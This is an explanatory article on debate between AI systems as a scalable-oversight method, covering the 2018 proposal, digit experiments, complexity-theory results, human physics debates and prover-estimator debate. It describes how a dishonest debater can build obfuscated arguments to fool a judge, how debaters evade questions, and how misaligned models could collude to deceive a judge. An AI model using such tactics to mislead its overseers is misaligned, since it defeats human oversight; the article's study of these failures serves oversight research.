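# AI debate as an oversight method: the baselines it is tested against and what the results establish

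## What is debate between AI systems, and what is it for?

Debate is a proposed way of supervising AI systems on questions that the supervisor cannot answer or check alone. Two AI systems, the debaters, argue about a question in front of a judge, who may be a person or a less capable AI model. The judge picks a winner, and that verdict either determines the answer or serves as the reward for training the debaters. Irving, Christiano and Amodei, then at OpenAI, set out the idea in *AI safety via debate* (2018).

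### Answers that nobody can check

Developers train many AI models by reinforcement learning: the model produces an answer, a person or a program scores it, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The method depends on the scores being right. This is easy for tasks a person can demonstrate, such as picking up a block. A person who can't demonstrate a task, such as a robot's backflip, may still recognise when it is done well. Scoring becomes unreliable when a person can't tell whether the finished work is good. OpenAI's *AI safety via debate* (2018), a plain-language companion to the paper, gives the example of an AI system that coordinates a large set of industrial robots. Michael (2024), in *Empirical Progress on Debate*, a talk on the research, gives the more familiar example of a big AI-written report on public policy or scientific experiments, which a reader who doesn't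 follow the science has no sound way to grade.

Researchers call this the problem of scalable oversight. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) used the term mainly for a shortage of time. Ideally, a cleaning robot's reward would reflect how happy the user would be after inspecting the office for a few hours. Nobody can do that for every training example, so developers use signals that are easier to check, such as visible dirt on the floor, which a robot can satisfy without doing the job. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) focus instead on the supervisor's limited ability, and want supervision that stays reliable after models reach broadly human-level performance. The term now covers both problems and applies to any AI system whose work the supervisor cannot fully check unaided.

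One remedy is to ask a second AI system to point out flaws in the first one's answer. But the supervisor may also be unable to tell a real but subtle flaw from an imaginary one. So the first system replies to the criticism, the second replies to that, and they continue until they reach a claim the supervisor can judge.

### The game, step by step

In its simplest form the 2018 game runs as follows.

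1. Both debaters receive the same question.
2. Each states an answer. The two answers may be the same.
3. The debaters take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. The judge reads the question, the answers and the statements, and names a winner.
5. One debater's gain is the other's loss (a "zero-sum" reward), and each tries to maximise its chance of winning.

The judge needs a rule for choosing the winner, and Irving and colleagues suggest rewarding whoever said "the most useful true thing". Each debater may choose its own position, including the same one as its opponent, so neither has to defend a falsehood.

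The debaters learn by self-play, in which a model trains against a copy of itself, as the Go program AlphaGo Zero did. This keeps the two sides about equally strong, which debate needs because a much stronger debater could tell lies that its opponent can't refute. Self-play also keeps the difficulty appropriate, since a beginner only has to beat another beginner and faces stronger opponents as it improves. Human judges are slow and expensive, so Irving and colleagues propose training another model to predict human verdicts and judge most of the debates. They also warn that self-play could go wrong if both debaters learn honesty and then forget how to expose lies because they no longer encounter any. One of them could then return to lying and win for a while.

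In the paper's worked example, two debaters, Alice and Bob, are asked where someone should go on holiday. Alice answers "Alaska" and Bob answers "Bali". The judge leans towards Bob because Bali is warmer. Alice then points out that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, which the judge had not considered. Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks.

The dispute began as a comparison of two destinations, which depends on taste and dozens of facts. Alice's rebuttal turned it into a question about a date, and Bob's reply turned that into a question about how long a passport office takes, which the judge can settle. Alice and Bob never discussed the beaches, the weather in February or the case for Hawaii. Alice could not have switched to Hawaii, because under the rules that would concede that Bali beats Alaska, and Bob would win.

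The exchange ends when a debater resigns because it no longer expects another statement to change the judge's mind, not when the judge feels sure. In this example, the judge might have felt sure of Bali after the opening answers and sure of Alaska one statement later, and at least one of those verdicts would have been wrong.

Irving and colleagues describe all possible arguments about a question as a tree, in which every point branches into its possible replies. The whole tree is far too large to show a person, but a debate follows a single path through it. If both debaters are strong, each will choose the replies that hurt the other most, so the result of one path is evidence about the whole tree. Irving and colleagues compare this with Go, where a novice who could not evaluate a champion's opening move can still watch two strong players finish the game and read the score. The comparison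 makes debate look somewhat more reliable than it is, because a debater can persuade a judge to pick the wrong winner, whereas the score in Go is fixed by the rules.

The method depends on the conjecture that, in this game, "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Irving and colleagues support it with an argument from computational complexity theory, but say that whether it holds in any given setting is an empirical question. If it holds, they hope that honesty is the best strategy for both debaters, so that neither gains by departing from it (a Nash equilibrium), and that training will find this strategy. The conjecture could fail because of the judge alone. For example, Alice might open with a falsehood the judge already believes, and Bob's sound refutation might rest on premises that both debaters accept but the judge rejects.

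### The digit experiment

In 2018 no language model could argue well enough to test debate in words, so Irving and colleagues tested it on MNIST, a standard collection of small images of handwritten digits.

The judge was an image classifier, a neural network trained in advance to name a digit from a few randomly chosen non-black pixels. It was right 59.4% of the time with six pixels and 48.2% with four, and the researchers did not train it further.

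Both debaters could see the whole image, but the judge, a classifier, could not. The researchers decided beforehand which debater would be honest. That debater declared the true digit and the other a false one. The debaters then took turns revealing one non-black pixel at a time until the judge had six, or four in the harder version. The winner was the debater whose digit the judge scored higher. A search program, rather than trained debaters, chose each move by simulating 10,000 continuations with full access to the judge, so the play was near the best possible against that particular judge.

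The honest side won on 88.9% of images with six pixels and on 85.2% with four. For each image, the program tried all nine false digits and counted a win for the liar if any of them fooled the judge. The percentages are therefore reasonably comparable to the judge's unaided accuracy in choosing among all ten digits, even though the judge compared only two digits in each game.

Much of the gain came from making the liar commit to a digit in advance. In a second version, the liar did not commit to a digit and won whenever the judge's top choice among all ten digits was wrong. The honest side's average win rate fell to 74.4% with six pixels and 59.7% with four. When the honest player also had to move first, its win rate with four pixels was 51.0%, barely better than with random pixels. This is a good reason to have both sides state their answers at the start, since a liar who can change answers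 partway through is much harder to catch.

The successful lies were concentrated on two digits, because it was easy to pass off a 5 as an 8 or a 4 as a 9. The researchers attributed this to their rule that players could reveal only pixels with ink on them, which meant an honest player could not point to a blank spot where an 8 would have had a stroke.

OpenAI attributes the overall result to an image probably containing more pixels that convincingly support the truth than pixels that convincingly support a lie, so that six pixels, half chosen honestly and half maliciously, beat six random ones. The 30-point gain is large and is a real finding about the structure of the game, but the game is quite different from natural-language argument. Unlike a sentence, a revealed pixel cannot be false, and the judge did not have to follow any reasoning or resist any rhetoric. The debaters knew more than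 the judge because they saw a picture the judge did not, whereas the proposal is ultimately about debaters that *think* better than the judge. Random pixels are also a weak baseline, and the results include no run in which a single player picks all the pixels, so they cannot separate the benefit of having an opponent from the benefit of choosing pixels carefully.

Irving and colleagues also built a website where people could play a version that relied more on words. Two human debaters see a photograph of a cat or a dog and describe it to a judge who cannot see it. They may lie about the photograph, but each may reveal one true pixel. For example, Alice says that a small rectangle contains a cat's green eye. Bob, who has to claim the animal is a dog, says that the green is a blade of grass. Alice then asks why there is no green above or below it. Lying was very difficult in these games, and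 OpenAI usually slowed the judge's questions to be fair to the liar. However, the games were played informally among colleagues, and the paper gives no win rates for them. It presents debate in natural language only as a proposal. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) reports that Kovařík extended the image work that year by using debate to train a classifier.

### Debate for training and debate for answering

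The 2018 proposal is a training method. Irving and colleagues note that once training is over, the model can give its answer without a debate. Brown-Cohen and Kenton take a similar approach in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, a post about their team's work at Google DeepMind. After training, they keep only the first response from one debater, Alice. Her opponent, Bob, is there to make the reward accurate. They liken Bob to a highly motivated defence attorney and accept that he may lie, provided that the pressure makes Alice's first answer correct.

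The alternative to using debate in training is to run a debate every time someone needs an answer, and let the judge decide after reading it. This is closer to the setting in *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), where the overseer is often a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer. It takes extra computation on every question, whereas the extra computation for debate in training stops when training ends.

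Many experiments prompt existing models to debate, without training anyone, partly because this is simpler. The researchers then measure how often the judge is right. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, did this on nine sets of questions. They called it a proxy for training, because the theoretical guarantee of accurate supervision applies only to debaters that have finished learning from the judge's verdicts. Bowman and colleagues also say that prompting can approximate debate, but that the full protocol needs a training objective that sets the two sides against each other.

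Researchers can measure whether debate helps the judge reach better verdicts and whether it makes the models more accurate, and one can improve without the other. In 2024, Michael singled out more accurate models as the outcome researchers really want and did not yet have. A judge might do well with today's debaters but badly after training has rewarded them thousands of times for whatever sways that judge.

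Training first is also safer, Brown-Cohen and Kenton argue, because models that are already misaligned could collude during a debate to fool the judge. They would therefore start debate training early, when collusion is unlikely, and only afterwards run occasional full debates to catch bad behaviour once the models are in use.

### The other thing called "debate"

A separate line of research uses "debate" for a procedure that has no judge and is better described as "multi-agent discussion". In *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate*, Du, Li and colleagues (2023) give a question to several copies of a language model, usually three. Each copy first answers alone. Then, for a set number of rounds, each reads the others' answers and writes a new one.

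One of their examples asks for the total number of gems in a treasure chest that holds 175 diamonds, 35 fewer rubies than diamonds, and twice as many emeralds as rubies. The first copy of the model makes an algebra mistake and gets 225, while the second gets the correct answer, 595. After each reads the other's work, the first changes its answer to 560 and the second keeps 595. After another round, both answer 595.

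The copies here aim for a common answer, so none wins or loses, and none has a reason to attack the others. Du and colleagues found their models rather "agreeable" about reaching one, and prompts that made the models more stubborn led to longer discussions and better final answers. In judged debate, disagreement is useful because it gives a weaker judge something to check, whereas agreement among models doesn't show that their answer is correct. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) make the same distinction between the two lines of research in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*. A result about one is not automatically evidence about the other.

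### Who argues for what

Experiments on judged debate also differ in how the debaters get their positions, and this affects what the numbers mean.

In the simplest arrangement, researchers take a question with one right and one wrong answer and assign one answer to each debater. In the main 2024 experiments by Kenton and colleagues, the two sides argued for three rounds before the judge chose. Assigning the answers guarantees disagreement and makes scoring easy, but one debater must always defend a false answer, which the original proposal avoids. Irving and colleagues nonetheless fixed the roles in their own digit experiment, reasoning that if an honest player beats any liar, honesty is the winning strategy and a debater trained to play well would adopt it.

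In "open debate", one debater, the protagonist, defends the answer it believes, and the antagonist has to defend the other. Kenton and colleagues studied this by reusing debates in which the sides had been assigned, rather than staging new ones. They labelled as protagonist whichever debater had argued for the answer that the same model gives when asked directly. That answer was correct on 88% of questions about an article hidden from the judge, 84% of text questions with nothing hidden, and 71% of questions involving images. A judge who always sided with the protagonist would therefore score well overall while approving every one of the stronger model's mistakes.

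In the last arrangement, a proposer writes its own answer, a critic assesses it, and the judge decides whether it is correct. Nobody needs to prepare a wrong alternative, so this works for open-ended tasks such as writing a program. In Elasky and colleagues' version, the critic may agree or disagree with the answer.

But whether a critic is free to agree depends on its reward. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), the paper behind the Google DeepMind post, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues trained a proposer and a critic on mathematics problems. They sampled the judge's verdict eight times per solution. If six of the eight verdicts favoured the proposer, it earned 0.75 and the critic earned 0.25. One version of the critic's instructions told it to be an "Honest Broker" and to confirm correct solutions. With these instructions, the critic often conceded early in training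 but rarely did by the end, because under that reward it gained only when the judge rejected the answer.

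## Why would the truthful side be expected to win?

Nobody has proved that lying is harder than refuting a lie when people argue in ordinary language. The theoretical support for this conjecture comes from computational complexity theory, which classifies problems by the time and memory a computer needs to solve them. Researchers replace the human judge with a simple algorithm, give the debaters unlimited ability, and work out which questions the judge can then settle.

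### One adviser, then two opponents

The judge in these results runs in polynomial time, which means the number of steps it takes grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. If the power is two, doubling the length quadruples the number of steps. Computer scientists use polynomial time as a rough definition of a practical amount of computing. With exponential growth, each added symbol can double the number of steps, and a question of a few hundred symbols would take too many to finish.

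The questions this judge can answer alone make up the class P. The class NP contains the questions whose "yes" answers have a proof short enough for the judge to check. For example, a school might ask whether any timetable avoids putting a pupil in two rooms at once. Finding such a timetable may mean searching through a huge number of them, but checking one is easy. A single adviser with unlimited computing power can therefore find a valid timetable, if one exists, and give it to the judge. If none exists, the adviser can't trick the judge into answering "yes", because no timetable will pass the check.

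Many questions seem to have no short proof of this kind. One example is whether the first player can force a win in a long board game. An adviser can name a good opening move, but the judge also needs to know that every reply to it loses. A second adviser who wants the opposite verdict will supply the strongest reply. Irving and colleagues write such questions in the form "there is a move such that, for every reply, there is a further move", and so on until the judge can see who has won. If the number of turns may grow polynomially with the question's length, the game can settle every question in PSPACE, the class of questions a computer can decide with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it runs. PSPACE contains all of NP, and most complexity theorists believe it is much larger.

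"AI Safety via Debate" proves that for any problem in PSPACE there is a polynomial-time judge under which perfect play gives the right answer. The proof takes two lines because alternating moves and replies are already a standard way to characterise PSPACE. The theorem mostly relabels the players of a well-understood game as debaters, so it shows less about argument than it might seem to.

The advantage of two advisers over one also depends on whether the judge's checking procedure is available as code. Adi Shamir proved in 1992 that a single adviser can convince a polynomial-time judge of any true claim in PSPACE, provided that the judge can ask it many rounds of randomly chosen questions. But his method rewrites the judge's checking procedure as algebra, which requires the procedure's code, and nobody has the code for a person's judgement. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) explain in *How to Avoid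 Debate* that researchers turned to two competing advisers for this reason, because the debate theorem still holds when the judge can only put questions to a human and read the answers.

Chen and colleagues object to assuming that the two models have equal abilities and that one of them is truthful. They prove that one model is enough to advise the judge in two special cases. In the first, the conclusion would still hold if a small fraction of the human answers were wrong, so the judge can spot-check. In the second, the answers follow a simple algebraic pattern. The theoretical case for a second debater is therefore strongest where a single error could overturn the conclusion.

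### Adding up 1,024 numbers

Suppose Alice and Bob disagree about the sum of a list of 1,024 numbers. The judge can add two numbers and can look up any entry, but has no time to add up the whole list. The true sum is 51,200, and Alice claims 51,207.

Alice must now give a subtotal for each half of the list. The judge checks that her subtotals add up to 51,207, so at least one of them has to be wrong. Say she gives 25,600 for the first half, which is right, and 25,607 for the second, which should also be 25,600. Bob picks the second half. Alice splits that half in two and gives a subtotal for each part, and Bob again picks a part with a wrong subtotal. After ten halvings, the disputed stretch has shrunk from 1,024 numbers to one. Alice has to claim that this entry is 57. The judge looks it up, finds 50, and rules for Bob.

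Alice could have split the error between the two halves, 3 in one and 4 in the other, but then Bob would have had two wrong halves to choose from. If she had told the truth throughout, Bob would have ended up disputing an entry that the judge could confirm. Either way, the judge does ten additions and one look-up.

Irving and colleagues use the same method to count prime numbers. For the primes below a 100-digit number, a little over 330 halvings narrow the dispute to a single number, and the judge tests whether it is prime. But Bob has to know which half contains the false count. With 1,024 numbers he can add them up, but counting these primes by the best method Irving and colleagues cite would take on the order of 10^50 steps.

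The theorem rests on conditions that the sum meets and most real disputes do not:

- Both sides play perfectly, so Bob never misses the wrong half. Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, point out that finding a flawed part may take far more computing than creating it.
- The judge makes no errors. One wrong look-up at the end reverses the result, however well both sides played.
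- The claim splits into parts that the judge can check, and everyone agrees how the parts combine. Irving and colleagues are confident of this when the parts combine by something like addition, but not in general.
- Nothing in the problem is random. In a simulation with random events, Alice could choose the events so that every single step looked plausible and the final outcome was wildly improbable.

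Irving and colleagues call these results "analogies only" and don't expect any trainable system to solve everything in PSPACE. The results give them hope that the debaters' ability, rather than the judge's, will limit what debate can do.

### Making honesty affordable

Assuming that debaters have unlimited computing power is awkward for a theory about whether lying is harder than refuting a lie, because such debaters can do any amount of computation. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) introduced a model in which the honest debater needs only polynomial time, roughly the work of doing the task once, to win against a liar with unlimited computing power. "Doubly-efficient" means that both the honest debater and the judge are efficient.

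The simplest protocol is for a task that someone could do in a long series of steps, some of which require a human judgement.

1. Alice carries out the task and writes down the result of every step.
2. Bob points to one step that he says is wrong.
3. The judge reads that step and the earlier results it depends on, and checks it with at most one human judgement.

If Alice's final answer is false, at least one step must be wrong, and Bob can find it by doing the task himself and comparing. If all her steps are right, any step Bob picks will pass. The number of human judgements stays the same however long the task is. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of training a model to draft legal contracts, where a misplaced comma can cost millions. No expert has time to read every draft, but with the protocol, the expert would read only a few disputed sentences.

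People also disagree with one another, so a second protocol uses probabilities. Suppose a model is reviewing studies of whether caffeine helps college students learn, and must leave out any with a clear methodological flaw. Alice leaves one out and states that a human rater would call it flawed with probability 3/4. If Bob challenges this, the judge polls raters, and Alice wins if the share who see the flaw is close enough to 3/4. The protocol also fixes the problem with random events by having Alice and Bob each contribute a random number to every such event, so that neither can control the outcome alone.

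The constant number of human judgements can be large. With the constants in the published protocol, settling one challenge would take about 20 million ratings for a task in which a small shift in raters' opinions moves the probability of the final answer by no more than the same amount. This is because the poll has to detect a discrepancy of 1/600. A more careful proof could presumably reduce the number a great deal. The number also grows with the square of the task's sensitivity to raters' opinions, and for very sensitive tasks the saving in human judgements disappears.

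The protocols also depend on human judgement in other ways. A person with unlimited patience must be able to check Alice's whole written record, which rules out reasoning that no human could follow. The debaters must predict human verdicts accurately, since Bob can't spot a bad step without knowing how the judge would rule on it. The verdicts must also be right, because if people consistently misjudge some kind of question, the protocol will repeat their mistake. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave judges who make such consistent errors as an open problem.

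A post from the UK government's AI Security Institute, *dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, proposes addressing the problem by letting Bob overrule a small fraction of human answers, so that Alice wins only if her argument still holds after those changes. The difficulty is deciding which set of questions to measure that fraction over. People might be wrong on only 1% of the questions they normally encounter, but debaters trained to win could learn to ask questions drawn almost entirely from that 1%.

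Writing everything down also limits where the method can be used. If a claim rests on 99 others, each of those on 99 more, and each of those on another 99, Alice and Bob have to work through 970,299 claims at the bottom level alone. Li and colleagues note that this is infeasible in most cases, even though the judge needs only one human judgement. Later protocols, beginning with the one in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), can handle such structures when the conclusion isn't too sensitive to small errors in the claims below it. They respond to the problem of obfuscated arguments, whose flaws neither side can locate.

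### How much the judge has to read

How much the judge has to read matters as well as how many judgements it makes. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) defines debate query complexity as the fewest bits (single yes-or-no symbols) a judge can read, from the question and the debate together, and still reach the right verdict whenever the honest side plays correctly.

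The main theorem shows that PSPACE/poly is exactly the class of questions a judge can settle by reading a number of bits proportional to the logarithm of the question's length. PSPACE/poly is PSPACE plus a modest amount of extra information that may depend on the question's length but not on its content. Doubling the question's length adds only a fixed number of bits to what the judge must read, so the judge needs to read very little to settle any question that an efficient debate can settle.

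In an ordinary debate, the judge would read the arguments and do a polynomial amount of checking. In the proof, Alice also writes out that checking, one elementary step at a time, and Bob points to a step he disputes. The judge reads only Bob's pointer and three more bits, which give the disputed step's result and its two inputs. If the checking takes *m* steps, the judge reads about log₂ *m* + 3 bits in total.

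The paper's figure of around 20 reads for a million-bit question, regardless of the problem's difficulty, is better understood as a minimum. When the answer depends on every bit of the question, any judge needs at least about 20 reads, and choosing at random what to read lowers this minimum by at most three. The maximum depends on the amount of checking. If the checking takes a trillion steps, the maximum is 43 reads, which is still tiny compared with a million bits.

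This doesn't mean that a person could supervise an enormous task by answering 20 questions about it. The judge uses nearly all of the reads to find out where Bob is pointing, then checks one operation of elementary logic. To understand a disputed sentence in a policy report, however, a person may have to read many pages, and a count of bits leaves out that effort. The theorem also again assumes debaters with unlimited computing power. The paper lists both weaker debaters and tests with real language models as open problems.

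### Debaters that have to learn

Proving that an honest winning strategy exists doesn't show that training will find it. In *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) study debaters that don't know at the start which arguments the judge will accept. In each round, a proposer answers a question, then exchanges arguments with a critic. Both debaters then see the judge's verdict, but never the true answer. Lechner and colleagues count how often the proposer's answer is false.

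In the first example, the same question, with two possible answers, comes up in every round, and the proposer can use either of two arguments. One is conclusive and leads the judge to the truth whatever the critic replies. With the other, the judge adopts the answer that the critic's reply supports. A critic that always agrees with the proposer can therefore let a false answer stand indefinitely. This critic still counts as optimal if the goal is to lose as few rounds as possible in the worst case, because the proposer then always uses the conclusive argument and every critic loses every round. With such a critic, the proposer is wrong in at least a quarter of all rounds on average. If the critic is instead judged only on rounds it could have won, it always contradicts the proposer, who then makes at most 1.5 mistakes on average over the entire run.

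This is more a warning about how researchers define a good critic than a forecast about training. A critic trained by ordinary reinforcement learning would keep losing winnable rounds if it echoed, so training would discourage echoing.

Even the better scoring rule isn't always enough. In a second example, debaters can satisfy it and still give false answers in half the rounds, while two debaters that cooperate to find the truth make at most one mistake. Lechner and colleagues conclude that training cooperative debaters deserves more attention. But their cooperative debaters pursue the truth by definition, and oversight has to find a way to make debaters do that. Irving and colleagues had considered rewarding both debaters for honesty, but rejected the idea because the two could agree on a consistent set of lies.

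The result about unreliable judges is more worrying. Suppose the best cooperating debaters would make *d* mistakes with a perfect judge, but the judge gives *k* wrong verdicts. In some problems, every learner will then make on the order of *k* times *d* mistakes. In ordinary learning, where the learner sees the correct answers except for *k* wrong ones, the number is *k* plus some smaller terms. Leaving constants aside, a judge who errs in 100 debates could cause about 500 false answers if *d* is 5, compared with not much more than 100 in ordinary learning. Lechner and colleagues constructed these problems as worst cases, and typical problems may lead to fewer mistakes. But the theorems about perfect play don't show that wrong verdicts could multiply in this way.

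Lechner and colleagues also doubt that computing power is the right way to describe the gap between debaters and judge. They think even a superhuman system is unlikely to solve the hardest problems in NP, let alone those in PSPACE. Its advantage would come from knowing facts about the world that people haven't learned, and a judge can't always check a fact by breaking it into smaller steps.

### From perfect players to language models

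None of these theorems quantifies how often a particular judge will be right after hearing two language models argue. Real debaters will play imperfectly, and Irving and colleagues raise the hope that nearly perfect play is nearly honest but call it "far from a solid argument". According to *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025), a developer who wanted to rely on debate would have to show that training has come close to a global equilibrium, where neither debater could do noticeably better by playing differently, and that human input rewards correct answers reliably enough.

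The judge's ability is just as uncertain. In principle, a person who knows no advanced mathematics can referee a dispute about a proof, because the debaters can narrow it to whether one statement follows from three others that both accept. Irving and colleagues ask whether people are good at checking logic that contains words they don't understand, and whether a debater could slip in a step that only looks logical. They think debate works above a threshold of judging ability, but the theory can't establish whether people are above it.

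Experiments with language models may not test these protocols. In the main experiments by Kenton and colleagues, for instance, neither model had to write out a complete record of its reasoning, and the verdict didn't depend on a single disputed step. The results of such debates wouldn't confirm or refute the theorems.

The theorems are also a poor guide to whether two debaters will beat one adviser in practice. In the NP model, a lone adviser can't deceive the judge, because a bad proof fails the check. A real judge might accept a bad argument from a lone adviser, or might let the opponent in a debate talk them out of a good one. Only experiments can show which happens more often.

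## What happens when neither side can locate the error?

The 2018 theorem assumes that Bob can always find the flaw in a false argument. In practice, both debaters may know that a conclusion is false without knowing which step is wrong. Researchers call a false argument "obfuscated" when it has so many steps that neither debater can find the bad one. A team at OpenAI ran into this problem in 2019 while testing debate with people.

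### People debating physics

In *Writeup* (2020), Barnes, Christiano and colleagues describe debates in which two people who understood a question stood in for advanced AI systems, and a judge who didn't understand it tried to pick the right answer. One debater was honest throughout and the other defended a wrong answer. The questions came from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short puzzles that need little calculation. For example, an ice cube with a large air bubble in it floats in water. When it melts, does the water level rise, fall or stay the same? (It stays the same.)

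The team first planned to show debate transcripts to online workers and compare their accuracy with two baselines: the judge's answer before reading anything, and the judge's answer after reading a single explanation, which might be right or wrong. They dropped this plan partly because the workers rushed. But debates still didn't work reliably with very able judges who could question the debaters and spent about an hour on each debate. The team then aimed instead for judges to be right more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes. They debated mostly among themselves and changed the rules whenever a debate failed. Their published accounts of particular debates are a useful list of ways debate can fail, but they didn't report how often it succeeded or failed.

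The first problem was that dishonest debaters evaded awkward questions by ignoring them, pretending not to understand them, or replying with questions of their own. The team responded with a stricter format in which, each round, both debaters made an argument of two to four claims in at most 250 characters, then objected to each other's claims. The next round was about one disputed objection, and the judge decided the whole debate based on the final round.

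The stricter format made ambiguity more of a problem. In a debate about an iceberg containing air, the dishonest debater argued that when the air escapes, the iceberg sinks lower and its displacement increases, so the water spills over. "Its displacement" could mean the water displaced by the ice alone, which increases but doesn't make the water spill. It could also mean the water displaced by the ice and air together, which doesn't increase. The dishonest debater could defend either half of the argument by switching to the meaning that the honest debater hadn't attacked.

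The team's answer was cross-examination. A debater may question a copy of the opponent, saved when the opponent made a statement. The copy doesn't know which part of the argument later came under attack, so it can't tailor its answer. If it says that "displacement" means the ice alone, the honest debater attacks the claim that water spills over. If it gives inconsistent answers, the honest debater shows the judge the contradiction. Saving a copy is easy with an AI model, but with people, the team let a debater who got an unexpected answer replay the debate from the earlier statement, which relied on good faith. In theory, cross-examination extends debate from PSPACE to NEXP, a class that includes questions with exponentially long proofs.

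Other changes closed smaller loopholes. Suppose a claim has a 98% chance of being true, and a dishonest debater puts it at 99.99%. A judge who rewards whoever gave the higher probability to the actual outcome will favour the dishonest debater 98% of the time. The team therefore used a scoring rule that gives honest estimates the highest score on average. They also deducted part of a debater's score for choosing what to discuss next, because dishonest debaters could otherwise keep returning to the same question.

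### One bad step in 1,000

None of these rules helped with arguments that were too long or confusing for either debater. Barnes found such an argument while playing both sides of a debate about how far water squirts from two pipes. She was sure that without friction the distances had to be equal, since otherwise someone could build a perpetual motion machine. But she could also use Bernoulli's principle, which links faster flow to lower pressure, to argue that one pipe would squirt farther. As the honest debater, she was fairly sure this argument was wrong but couldn't find the error.

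*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) reports that a dishonest debater can often deliberately construct an argument whose error neither side can locate. Suppose Alice defends a false conclusion with an argument of 1,000 steps. One step is false, and neither she nor Bob knows which. If Bob can challenge only one step, he has to pick at random, so Alice wins 999 debates in 1,000 on average. To have an even chance of finding the flaw, he would need the judge to check 500 steps, which would take more than 80 hours at ten minutes a step.

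The judge can't just reject long arguments, because sound ones look almost identical to flawed ones. Suppose all 1,000 steps are true. A dishonest Bob can still say there is a mistake somewhere and that he can't find it, which is what an honest Bob says about the flawed argument. If the judge initially considers the two cases equally likely, checking one random step and finding it correct raises the probability that the argument is sound from 50% to 50.025%. After 500 correct steps, it is still only 67%.

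Constructing a flawed argument of this kind isn't hard, and Alice can do it without knowing anything that Bob doesn't. To defend a false claim F, she picks a related claim A that seems about 50% likely, and asserts both "A is true" and "if A is true, then F is true". Because F is false, exactly one of these assertions must be false, but nobody can tell which without knowing whether A is true. She can then split each assertion in the same way. After ten rounds, she has 1,024 claims, of which one is false.

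Barnes and Christiano also give an example from number theory. A computer can quickly prove that a very large number is not prime without finding any of its factors. A dishonest debater says the number is prime because it has no factor below some value X and none above it. The honest debater knows that one of these statements is false, but reliably identifying which one would amount to factoring the number, and nobody knows an efficient way to do that. Barnes and Christiano think the honest debater could win this debate by explaining that the proof is far easier to check than the search for factors.

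The physics arguments had no such giveaway, because honest arguments were long too, reaching about 30 claims with less than half of the argument written out. To side with the honest debater on a single claim, the judge often needed to be at least 99% sure. If 30 independent claims are each 99% likely to be true, the chance that all of them are true is only 74%. Experts can be confident without such an argument because they have solved many similar problems and can sense when an approach is going wrong, but a layperson can't check that intuition.

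Barnes and Christiano concluded that debate can verify only arguments that are short enough for random checks to find a flaw, or robust enough to hold despite a few errors. They believe that neither kind can justify many important decisions. The doubly-efficient protocol of Brown-Cohen and colleagues avoids this problem but requires one debater to write out every step.

### Estimating the flaw instead of finding it

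Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (April 2025) still described the problem as a subject of active research. Two months later, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras proposed prover-estimator debate in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*. Bob, the estimator, estimates how likely each part of Alice's argument is to be true and no longer has to find the flaw. Alice, the prover, is rewarded only if she can tell which of his estimates are wrong.

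1. Alice answers a yes-or-no question, and Bob gives his probability that the answer is yes.
2. Alice says whether Bob's probability is too high, too low or about right. She then splits the claim into a few subclaims.
3. Bob gives probabilities for the subclaims, including how they depend on one another.
4. A program compares Bob's new probabilities with his old one. If they imply that the claim is likelier than he first said, and Alice had called his number too low, he pays her in proportion to the difference. If she got the direction wrong, she pays him. If she said "about right", nobody pays.
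5. Alice picks a subclaim, and the two repeat the process on it.
6. When the claims are simple enough, a person judges the last one. Bob pays Alice, or she pays him, according to how far his probability was from the verdict and whether she predicted the direction.

Alice is also more likely to earn a small opening payment if Bob's first estimate agrees with her answer. Later payments are larger, so if Alice is honest and loses money while Bob lies consistently, she can win it back when he contradicts himself or the person's verdict contradicts him.

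Suppose Alice splits her false 1,000-step argument into ten parts, each part into ten sections and each section into ten steps. Bob knows the conclusion is false but not where the flaw is. He gives the conclusion a 0% probability of being true, each part 90%, each section 99% and each step 99.9%. These numbers are consistent because he also says exactly one of the ten parts is false. Whichever step Alice picks, the person will find it true 999 times out of 1,000. If she calls Bob's 99.9% too low, she gains 0.001 in each of those cases and loses 0.999 in the other, so on average she gains nothing. She would have done better to give the true answer and collect the opening payment.

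### Arguments that can survive small doubts

Bob could give the same numbers when all 1,000 steps are true. Alice would call them too low, and the person would confirm whichever step she picked, but she would earn only 0.001. The protocol therefore works for true conclusions only if Alice has a *stable* argument, in which small doubts about the subclaims can't add up to a large doubt about the conclusion. Formally, if each subclaim has at most probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion must have at most probability ρε of being wrong. The argument is more stable when ρ is smaller.

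Suppose 66 of 99 studies find that a drug works, and Alice claims that a majority do. Her claim fails only if at least 17 of the 66 are wrong. To reject it outright, Bob has to assign the supporting studies an average error probability of about 26%, and Alice can gain from an exaggeration that large. Here ρ is about 4. If only 50 of the 99 studies support the drug, one wrong study is enough to overturn the majority. Bob can then reject the claim by assigning each supporting study only a 2% chance of being wrong, and ρ is 50.

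An argument whose ten parts must all be true has a ρ of 10, and most mathematical proofs have this form. The researchers set a maximum ρ in advance, and the payments grow by that factor each round. If the maximum is 4, Bob would pay Alice about 0.004 for agreeing with her sound 1,000-step argument from the start, but only 0.001 on average for doubting it, so he does better by doubting it even though it is sound.

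According to the main theorem, an honest Alice who has a stable argument and can answer every subclaim correctly can secure a minimum average reward against any Bob. If she lies, some Bob can keep her average reward close to zero, even if her argument is unstable and neither of them can find the flaw. The drawback of this protection is that the protocol also rejects true conclusions for which Alice has only unstable arguments.

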